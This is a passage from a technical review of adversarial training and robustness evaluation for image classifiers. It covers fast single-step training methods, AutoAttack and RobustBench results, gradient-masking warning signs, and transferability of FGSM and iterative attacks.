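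The random start also only shifted the collapse to a larger perturbation budget. In these experiments, plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 worked up to a budget of 6/255, and random-start training worked up to 9/255. At 10/255, the random-start networks had 0% accuracy under PGD.

### Penalising gradients that disagree

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tracked gradient alignment, their measure of how straight the loss is. In a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM at 8/255, three measurements changed abruptly around epoch 23:

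| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Until the collapse, PGD never raised the average loss more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single step was a good training attack.

The same collapse occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which amplifies pixel noise. On an unmodified image, most of its outputs were negative, so the ReLUs after it stayed off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

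Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the loss on FGSM examples, where x + η is a random point in the box:

λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇L(θ, x, y), ∇L(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way, regardless of their lengths, so it encourages the loss to be closer to linear without directly reducing its slope. The penalty prevented the collapse at every budget Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried on CIFAR-10, up to 32/255.

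GradAlign is slow because it requires differentiating through gradients. Training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. The weight λ also needs tuning. For CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.2 at a budget of 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255.

### N-FGSM: more noise and no clipping

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, prevented the collapse by making the training changes larger. Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as a change to the training image that does not count towards the attack's budget:

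x_adv = x + η + ε · sign(∇L(θ, x + η, y)), with each entry of η uniform between −2ε and 2ε

The method does not clip the result back to the box around the original image, so a pixel can move by as much as 3ε. The mean squared change is (2ε)²/3 + ε², or 2.33ε², about three times that of random-start FGSM.

Clipping can cancel most of the gradient step. Suppose that ε = 8, a pixel's original value is 120 and the random start has moved it to 127. If the gradient at that pixel is positive, a step of 10 takes it to 137 and clipping returns it to 128, so the step has moved the pixel by only 1. N-FGSM always keeps the full step. In de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, clipping lowered robustness more as the noise grew.

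Lengthening the FGSM step without adding noise did not prevent collapse at ε = 8/255. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% accuracy under PGD, but a step of 1.5ε gave 0%. Training on noise alone protected networks only against small perturbation budgets.

These results show that training can avoid the collapse without shortening the change. The two findings are compatible if the collapse depends on whether the loss stays nearly linear over the length of the step. A shorter step needs the loss to be nearly linear over a shorter distance, while noise seems to make the loss itself more linear. Plots by de Jorge and colleagues support this explanation, since the loss was almost linear after training with N-FGSM or GradAlign but badly distorted after the other two methods had collapsed.

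Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, arrived at a similar remedy by simplifying GradAlign. They first compared the network's class scores at the two points instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then found they could drop the comparison and keep only the noise on the image.

### Which single-step methods match PGD training?

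de Jorge and colleagues trained the same type of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, without stopping early. The table gives accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts, at the budget used in training:

| ε | Plain FGSM | Random start | GradAlign | N-FGSM | PGD, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.4% | 78.6% | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| 4/255 | 67.1% | 66.1% | 67.1% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
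| 6/255 | 56.3% | 54.9% | 56.3% | 56.6% | 58.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 46.1% | 48.1% | 48.1% | 51.3% |
| 10/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 41.6% | 45.0% |
| 12/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.5% | 36.4% | 39.9% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.6% | 27.7% | 32.2% |

All four single-step methods come within one percentage point of PGD training at 2/255, and none does at 4/255 or above. Up to 6/255, plain FGSM does as well as the more elaborate methods. N-FGSM is 3.2 points behind PGD training at 8/255 and 4.6 points behind at 16/255, but it does not collapse.

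Adding a second gradient step doesn't guarantee robustness either. Training with two-step PGD gave 49.6% at 8/255, but at 16/255 it averaged only 9.6% over three runs.

The budget at which training collapses depends on the network and the dataset. With VGG-16, an older convolutional design, plain FGSM still gave 44.0% at 8/255 and collapsed only at 10/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues saw plain FGSM collapse while random-start training kept 16.5%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen the reverse at the same budget, where the random-start network collapsed after three epochs. Repeating ImageNet training takes a lot of compute, so chance may explain the difference.

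#### The 2026 benchmark

Newer methods have almost closed the gap on small images. In April 2026, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast training methods using the same code and settings. They trained each network for 100 epochs and averaged the results over three runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and the accuracies are under AutoAttack:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
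|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 min |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 min |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 min |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 44 min |
| FGSM-FUAP | 49.7% | 26.0% | 19.1% | 49 min |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 min |
| PGD without weight averaging | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 116 min |
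| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 min |
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 min |

LIET, FGSM-PGI and FGSM-FUAP come within one point of the best PGD training on all three datasets. LIET removes label information during training, which fits the finding that networks can predict the label from an FGSM pattern. FGSM-PGI starts each step from gradient information saved earlier, and FGSM-FUAP starts from patterns that work on many images. NuAT, which penalises inconsistent outputs near an image, nearly matches PGD training on CIFAR-10 but does much worse on the other two datasets.

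The paper does not state ε, but it was probably 8/255. N-FGSM's 47.8% is closest to the 44.4% that de Jorge and colleagues measured with AutoAttack at that budget, and the benchmark's addition of weight averaging and label smoothing may explain the difference.

Pan and Yao say that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but the result depends on the version of PGD training and on the test. The fast methods used weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights, so the fair comparison is with PGD training that also uses it. LIET beat that version by 1.8 points under a 50-step PGD attack but trailed it by 0.5 points under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET and FGSM-FUAP, so an independent replication would be useful.

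The benchmark results also don't show some collapses, because Pan and Yao scored each run using the saved weights that did best against ten-step PGD. Even with this scoring, results for random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across runs, compared with 0.4 for N-FGSM.

#### Fine-tuning a network that is already robust

Plain FGSM does much better when the network is already robust. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) took two vision transformers that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them (trained them further on a new task). They used five image datasets and four forms of fine-tuning, from updating every weight to training only the final layer.

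Fine-tuning with plain FGSM did not collapse in any of these tests at 4/255 or 8/255. Swin, one of the two transformers, was on average 0.39 points less accurate under ten-step PGD when fine-tuned with FGSM than with seven-step PGD at 4/255, and 1.39 points less accurate at 8/255. For the other transformer, the gap at 8/255 was 1.85 points. Fine-tuning with FGSM took about a quarter of the time that seven-step PGD took.

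These figures are the highest each network reached during fine-tuning. Zhao and Bagchi also ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images from each of two datasets, and the average gap was between 0.1 and 0.5 points at both budgets. By the one-point standard, plain FGSM matched PGD fine-tuning on average at 4/255 under both tests. At 8/255, it did so only under AutoAttack on those two datasets.

Neither a random start nor GradAlign improved on plain FGSM here. On Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories, average accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 53.7% for plain FGSM, 53.3% with a random start and 53.7% with GradAlign, which took 51% longer. One likely reason is that adversarially trained networks already have a nearly linear loss, so these methods have little to correct.

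Zhao and Bagchi suggest that training fewer weights also helps, because it limits how far the network's features can change. On Caltech256, FGSM training collapsed at 16/255 when they updated every weight, but remained stable up to 32/255 when they trained only the final layer. At 32/255, though, the network was only about half as robust as one fine-tuned with PGD, which they attribute to the weakness of a single step over such a large box.

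## What do modern attacks find that a single step misses?

Even on networks trained to resist iterative attacks, FGSM misses many errors. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, stronger attacks fool such networks on roughly 10 to 13 more images in every hundred than FGSM does. On networks whose gradients mislead attacks, FGSM can miss errors on nearly every image.

### Networks trained against PGD

The PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues were an early success against iterative attacks, and researchers still use them as a reference point. They had these accuracies:

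| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| PGD with the number of steps used in training | 50.0% (7 steps) | 93.2% (40 steps) |
| Strongest PGD tested | 45.8% (20 steps) | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) |

On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, FGSM missed errors on at least 10.3% of the test images, down from 29% on the wide network with standard training, probably because PGD training leaves the loss closer to a straight line. The seven-step attack used in training also missed errors on at least 4.2% of the images.

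On MNIST, restarts strengthened the attack more than extra steps did. Increasing the steps from 40 to 100 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%, while running 40 steps from each of 20 starting points lowered it to 90.4%.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs ended in different places but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

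The conjecture has held up fairly well for these networks under the max norm. Later attacks lowered the accuracy of the released CIFAR-10 network to 44.0% and that of the MNIST network to 88.5%. It failed under a limit on the Euclidean length of the change. PGD found hardly any errors in the MNIST network, even with a budget of 4.5, which is enough to turn some digits into others. An attack that used the network's predictions instead of its gradients found far more. The network's first layer had learned to threshold the pixels, which may have hidden the useful gradients.

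### Improving on PGD

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. They replaced both and added two attacks that work differently from PGD.

#### Adaptive steps

Their version of PGD, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the box, and shortens them when progress stalls. In a run of 100 steps, it checks for this after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since that check and the step size was not halved there. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. Each move combines three-quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move, which carries the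 search past small bumps in the loss.

#### Losses that do not saturate

Cross-entropy can give an attacker no gradient at all. Write z for the network's class scores, which it converts into probabilities p. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is then

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ p_i∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i

When the network is almost certain of the correct class y, every term is close to zero. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's score is higher by 2, which gives the wrong class a probability of 12%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the network's answers but reduces that probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient is zero too. FGSM then adds zero to every pixel and returns the original image.

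Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), compares the scores directly:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If a network gives three classes scores of 6, 4 and 1, and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4. Multiplying all three scores by 100 doesn't change it. The loss is positive only when the network's answer is wrong, so raising it leads more directly to an error than raising the cross-entropy does.

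Changing the loss reduced accuracy more than changing the step rule. Across 43 defended models, average accuracy was 54.84% under the version of PGD that was most often strongest, run with cross-entropy loss. APGD lowered it to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the DLR loss.

#### Targets in place of restarts

Random restarts repeat an attack from different starting points, but each run has the same objective. Croce and Hein instead ran APGD once towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the nine targeted runs beat five random restarts on 35 of 36 models. On one CIFAR-10 network, the targeted runs lowered accuracy from 40.3% to 33.6%.

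#### A search without gradients

Square Attack makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, judging them only by the network's class scores. It needs far more attempts than a gradient attack, but it does not use gradients, so misleading ones cannot misdirect it.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined these methods into AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune:

| Attack | Purpose | Runs | Length of each run |
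|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Raise the loss | 1 | 100 steps |
| APGD with DLR | Reach a chosen wrong class | 9 | 100 steps |
| FAB | Find the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class | 9 | 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Search without gradients | 1 | 5,000 queries |

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. This rule matters because attacks with similar success rates can cause errors on different images.

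Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers on defences. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The exception was the network from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. Its designers had tested it with 200 steps of PGD from 180 starting points.

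Five of the CIFAR-10 defences show why one kind of attack is not enough. Besides PGD training and the random-start single-step training of Wong and colleagues, they include a method based on "neural level sets", which controls the position of the network's boundaries. Bilateral adversarial training alters both images and labels, using a single targeted step for the images. The last, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, so the network's response jumps as the image changes. The budget is 8/255 or almost exactly that:

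| Defence | Original paper | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Random-start single step | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
| Neural level sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Bilateral training | 58.60% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
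| k-winners-take-all | 52.40% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The original tests of the first two defences were off by only about three percentage points, so the robustness that random-start training gave on CIFAR-10 was mostly real. The drop was larger on MNIST, where AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of another network by Wong and colleagues from 88.8% to 82.9%.

The cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy on the level-set network only from 81.3% to 79.7%, because the network's class scores were so large that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Ordinary PGD worked much better after Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the network's predictions. On k-winners-take-all, FAB found no errors and the gradient-free search did best.

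AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, but the bound can be tight. A proof shows that one MNIST network's worst-case accuracy at ε = 0.3 is at least 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so the true figure lies between these two values, which are 0.64 points apart.

Defences that add randomness produce a different gradient each time an attacker computes it, so Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step. One CIFAR-10 model that combined randomness with adversarial training then fell from a reported 52.8% accuracy under attack to 26.3%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

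### RobustBench and the current record

AutoAttack is the default test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. In a snapshot from late 2020, an undefended CIFAR-10 network scored 94.78% on unmodified images and 0.00% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The leading network scored 65.87% under attack.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared all the defended models on the leaderboard with undefended ones. The 98 models in the CIFAR-10 track at 8/255 averaged 53.44% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best, a very large residual network, scored 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unmodified images. AutoAttack therefore still fools it on at least 18% of the test images, which it classifies correctly when they are unmodified.

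Robustness also reduces accuracy on unmodified images. Bunzel found that the 98 models were on average 12.0 points less accurate on these images than the best undefended model, and 7.6 points less accurate than undefended models of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet at 4/255, 30 defended models averaged 46.69% accuracy under AutoAttack.

FGSM still overstates the robustness of new networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tested a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 that scored 63.6% under FGSM, 58.4% under 20-step PGD and 50.6% under AutoAttack. The same design with a different defence scored 61.9%, 53.3% and 49.6%. The first network led by 5.1 points under PGD but only about one point under AutoAttack, so a weaker test can exaggerate a new method's benefit as well as each network's robustness.

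Researchers sometimes shorten AutoAttack to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40. Its measured accuracies were about half a point higher than those on the leaderboard. FGSM, by comparison, overstated the activation-amplification network's robustness by 13 points.

Designers can tune a defence to defeat a fixed test. *RobustBench*, the paper introducing the leaderboard, therefore invites adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence. If a different attack finds a lower accuracy under attack than AutoAttack did, the leaderboard uses the lower figure. It also restricts the kinds of model it accepts, because a standard attack cannot reliably measure the robustness of every design.

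### Successors and critics

A high loss does not guarantee a wrong answer. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give two altered versions of the same CIFAR-10 image within a budget of 8/255:

| Altered image | Probability of the correct class | Highest wrong probability | Cross-entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | Correct answer |
| Second | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | Wrong answer |

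An image can have a higher loss than one that fools the network and still be classified correctly, because its remaining probability is spread over many wrong classes and none overtakes the correct one. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore favours the correctly classified image. FGSM has the same problem because it uses the gradient of the same loss.

Liu and colleagues found such failures on 1.5% to 3% of test images when they ran PGD on adversarially trained networks. Their attack, SDM (sequential difference maximization), first lowers the probability of the correct class. It then lowers those of the second, third and later-ranked classes in turn, so that one wrong class can become the most probable. After 500 steps against a PGD-trained ResNet-34, its success rate was 58.8%, compared with 56.6% for PGD and 57.3% for APGD. Across four defences on CIFAR-10, it beat APGD by an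 average of 4.2 points.

SDM would not necessarily lower RobustBench scores by the same four points, because APGD is only part of AutoAttack, whose targeted runs already address much of the same problem. Liu and colleagues found SDM comparable to the full AutoAttack, and the two together stronger than either alone. They chose the number of stages by experiment, so SDM may need new settings for other networks.

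Software can weaken an attack as much as its design does. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks. It scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result from all the attacks across a range of budgets. APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Differences such as the choice of loss or number of restarts can cause such gaps, so naming a strong attack in a paper doesn't guarantee that the test was strong.

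*Auto-ART* (2026) automates part of the checking. Before the main attacks, it screens a model for signs of gradient masking, including a large difference between white-box and black-box results. Its trial used ten RobustBench models, but the strongest had a robust accuracy of 70.69%, well below the current leader's.

New attacks continue to find errors that established ones miss. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studied a different budget, where an attacker may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Over a set of CIFAR-10 models, its attack succeeded in 455 cases where sAA, an established attack for this budget, failed. But sAA succeeded in 263 cases where the new attack failed, so neither could replace the other.

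### What a single-step result proves

If an FGSM image fools a model, the model is not robust on the original image at that ε. The tester can confirm this by running the model once on the FGSM image, even if the gradient was poor. The result also holds for every larger budget, because a larger box contains the smaller one. So if a step of 4/255 succeeds and a step of 8/255 in the same direction fails, the model is still vulnerable at 8/255.

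A tester can therefore try several step lengths with one gradient and count an image as vulnerable if any of them works. This method would have caught some of the ImageNet photographs that a longer step moved back into the correct class.

A failed step shows only that one altered image did not fool the model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, so proving it robust means ruling out every attack. A failed step is informative if the tester already knows that the loss is nearly linear throughout the box, but FGSM alone cannot establish that.

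Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put a number on what an attack misses. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as

obscurity = true adversarial risk − risk measured with that attack

Adversarial risk is the highest loss within each image's box of allowed perturbations, averaged over all images. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, adversarial risk is the worst-case error rate. The obscurity to an attack is the true risk minus the risk measured with that attack. The true risk is usually unknown, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on the obscurity. For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the obscurity to FGSM is at least 10.3 points. The wide network trained on FGSM examples scored 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Since accuracy cannot fall below zero, its obscurity to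 FGSM is exactly 95.1 points.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used set of guidelines, concludes that FGSM can be part of an evaluation but should never be the only attack. It also warns against testing a model only with the attack used to train it, since the model may have adapted to that attack. Running several nearly identical attacks, such as PGD and the basic iterative method, adds little.

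Weaker attacks are still useful for comparing undefended models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used a milder test because AutoAttack reduced nearly all such models to less than 10% accuracy, which left little difference to measure. A milder test can show which models fail more easily, but a high score on it is not evidence of security.

### A defence that failed under a direct attack

The High-level Guided Denoiser, a defence from 2017, passed images through a network meant to remove adversarial changes before classification. Its original evaluation used examples made without access to the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues repeated that kind of test on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255 and measured 75% accuracy. When they attacked the defended model directly, accuracy fell to 0%.

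The first test measured whether the denoiser removed changes designed for a different model, so it gave little evidence about changes designed to survive the denoiser. An attacker who knows about a defence can account for it when calculating the changes, so a test that leaves it out may miss all the important errors.

Many defences of that period had similar problems. Athalye and colleagues examined nine from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradients being missing, random or otherwise unusable. They broke six of these completely and one partly.

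One method from Athalye and colleagues deals with processing that blocks the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM does nothing. The method applies the processing normally when computing the network's answer, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding, the approximation can treat the output as equal to the input. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it is good enough to find inputs the network gets wrong.

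### Warning signs in a test

Some results are signs that an attack has missed errors, even when the tester has no stronger attack to compare it with. Athalye and colleagues list five of these signs, and the 2019 guidelines recommend checking for most of them.

An iterative attack should do at least as well as a single step, because it has all the same information and more. If it does worse, it may be stuck or have a bad step size. The problem can be in the attack rather than the defence. On an undefended ImageNet network, one step towards the least likely class slightly outperformed the basic iterative method at small perturbation budgets.

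**A black-box attack can beat a white-box attack.** On k-winners-take-all, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.4%, while the best gradient attack reduced it only to 32.3%. Access to gradients should only help, because a white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack. Square Attack also did best, or tied for best, on all nine defended MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested.

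Uesato and colleagues used another gradient-free method, SPSA, to look for such cases. SPSA shifts every pixel by a small amount in a random direction, measures the loss there and after the opposite shift, and estimates the slope from the difference. It averages many of these estimates to choose the direction of the next step. Because the two points are a finite distance apart, the estimate can reveal a trend that the gradient at a single point misses.

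**Errors do not approach 100% as ε grows.** One example is the 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 that Mądry and colleagues criticised. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same grey. With ten equally common classes, a model can then be right on at most 10% of the images, so the reported figure would be at least 60 points too high.

A single-step attack may not cause more errors when given a larger budget, even on an undefended network, as the ImageNet results showed. A larger box contains every adversarial example in the smaller one, so accuracy under a sound attack should not rise as ε grows. To check for this, the guidelines advise plotting accuracy against ε until accuracy reaches zero or the level of guessing.

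**Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points in the box of allowed perturbations around an image. If any of them fools the model on an image where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack needs improvement.

The guidelines also include a check that an iterative attack runs for enough steps. Doubling the number of steps should not find more errors. For perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally stop improving in under 1,000 steps of size 1/255, according to the guidelines. The seven-step attack on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network would have failed this check, since 20 steps found more errors.

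Passing all the checks does not prove that a model is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticised researchers for treating the five signs as a complete test, especially for defences that add random noise. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

A model trained with bilateral adversarial training, for example, passed one of these checks. Its accuracy was 59.1% under APGD with cross-entropy and 64.2% under Square Attack, so the white-box attack was stronger, as it should be. Both figures were also close to the 58.6% in the original paper. But the targeted attacks found many more errors, and the model's worst-case accuracy was at most 29.35%.

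## Do single-step examples fool models the attacker cannot inspect?

Single-step examples made on one model often fool another. On ImageNet, FGSM images that changed each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale and were made on one network raised a second network's error rate from about 22% to 52%. Early studies found that single-step attacks transferred better than simple iterative ones, but iterative attacks designed for transfer now transfer far better than either.

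### Attacking through a substitute

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the step on a model they own, called the source or surrogate, and submits the altered image to the target. The attacker needs neither the target's gradients nor trial runs on it. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish this from an interactive attack, where the attacker also queries the target and learns from its outputs.

The attack works when the two models' slopes tend to agree. Write g for the source's gradient and h for the target's. The step moves each pixel by ε · sign(gᵢ), so a straight-line approximation of the target's loss rises by

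ε · ( h₁ · sign(g₁) + … + h_d · sign(g_d) )

Suppose the target's slopes all have the same size and the two models agree on the sign at 60% of the pixels. The changes to those pixels raise the loss and the changes to the other 40% lower it, so the net gain is 20% of what a white-box step would achieve. Random noise typically achieves only about 2%, by the earlier calculation for CIFAR-10.

### Which examples to count

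Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet photographs on one undefended Inception v3 network and tried them on another with different starting weights. At ε = 16, they measured:

| Attack | Source's error rate | Transfer rate | Target's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| Basic iterative method | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

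The transfer rate is the share of images the target got wrong, among those the source classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. This measure suits an attacker who tests each example on their own model and submits only those that fool it. The target's error rate covers all 1,000 images, so it suits an attacker who has to alter every image.

FGSM leads by ten points on the first measure but by only one on the second, too small a gap to rank the two attacks on 1,000 images. The gap narrows because the basic iterative method fools the source more often. These networks misclassify about 22% of unmodified images, so FGSM newly fooled the source on roughly 43% of images and the basic iterative method on 56%. Multiplying these shares by the transfer rates gives 24% of all images for FGSM and 26% for the basic iterative method.

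FGSM keeps a clear lead in top-5 error, the share of examples for which the correct class is not among the target's five most probable answers. The target's top-5 error was 28% under FGSM, 17% under the basic iterative method and 12% under the least-likely-class attack.

A larger perturbation budget ε also increases transfer more than it increases success against the source model. When Kurakin and colleagues raised ε from 8 to 16, the number of examples that fooled the source rose by less than 1% for each attack, but the number that also fooled the target rose by more than 20%.

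### Do iterative attacks overfit the source?

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit the source model's particular weights. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea by comparing crafting an adversarial example to training a model. The adversarial example is what gets fitted, the source model serves as the training data, and the target model serves as the test data. FGSM underfits because it relies on a single linear approximation, while an iterative attack can overfit by ending in a small region of inputs that only the source model misclassifies.

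If this is right, more steps should make transfer worse. Dong and colleagues found that a plain iterative attack on Inception v3 fooled other networks less and less often as the number of steps rose from one to ten. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) reports the same decline with VGG-16 as the source and 10,000 ImageNet images. The plain iterative attack succeeded 36.1% of the time on average with the usual ten steps and 51.6% at its best setting, which was probably close to a single step.

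Attacking several sources at once should reduce overfitting, just as more data does in training. Dong and colleagues averaged the class scores of three networks, attacked the average and tested the result on a fourth. The plain iterative attack beat FGSM on all four targets, by 8 to 26 percentage points. With Inception v3 as the target, it succeeded on 72.1% of images, compared with 45.7% for FGSM. With only one source, FGSM did better in ten of the 12 source-target pairings of the same four networks.

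#### Cases where iterative examples transfer better

Iterating does not always harm transfer, even from a single source model. Mądry and colleagues attacked their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with examples made on an independently trained copy. The PGD examples were slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 64.2%, compared with 67.0% for FGSM. Accuracy was at least 14 points higher under transferred PGD examples than under white-box PGD, and 11 points higher for FGSM. PGD may therefore have overfitted a little to the copy, but not enough to make it the weaker attack.

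One likely reason is that PGD training makes the loss closer to linear, which leaves fewer small regions of high loss for an iterative attack to find. The two copies were also trained similarly, so they probably share weaknesses. *RobustBlack* (2024) supports this second explanation. Against robust targets, transfer attacks succeeded 6.4 points more often from robust sources than from ordinary ones, but against an undefended ResNet-50, ordinary sources did better by 35.2 points.

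In CIFAR-10 tests by Na and colleagues, iterative examples from one undefended network fooled another more often than FGSM examples did. The two networks had the same design but different starting weights. The same was true of the two Inception networks on ImageNet, yet iterating gave no advantage there. Overfitting to the source therefore seems to depend on the dataset, the network and the attack settings.

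#### The size of the change

Part of FGSM's advantage may come from making larger changes. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε. An attack with ten steps of ε/10 moves a pixel that far only if the slope has the same sign at every step. If the slope is positive at seven steps and negative at three, the pixel ends 0.4ε from its original value.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) found that transfer correlated much more strongly with the Euclidean length of the change to the input than with its max norm. Two attacks with the same max-norm limit ε can have very different Euclidean lengths, so comparing them at equal ε does not show whether a difference in transfer comes from overfitting or from one attack making a smaller change.

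### How iterative attacks overtook the single step

#### Momentum

Dong and colleagues kept the iterative attack but made each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. Their method, MI-FGSM, updates a running total m and then steps in the direction of its sign:

mᵗ⁺¹ = μ · mᵗ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + α · sign(mᵗ⁺¹)

Dividing by the L1 norm keeps an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The factor μ sets how much of the old total to keep. Transfer was best near μ = 1, the setting that adds up all the gradients so far.

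Suppose a pixel's normalised slopes over four steps are +3, −1, −1 and +2, in arbitrary units. A plain iterative attack moves the pixel up, down, down and up, which returns it to where it started. The momentum attack follows the running totals, which are 3, 2, 1 and 3, so it moves the pixel up all four times. Momentum therefore carries the image past small local peaks in the source model's loss and makes the total change larger.

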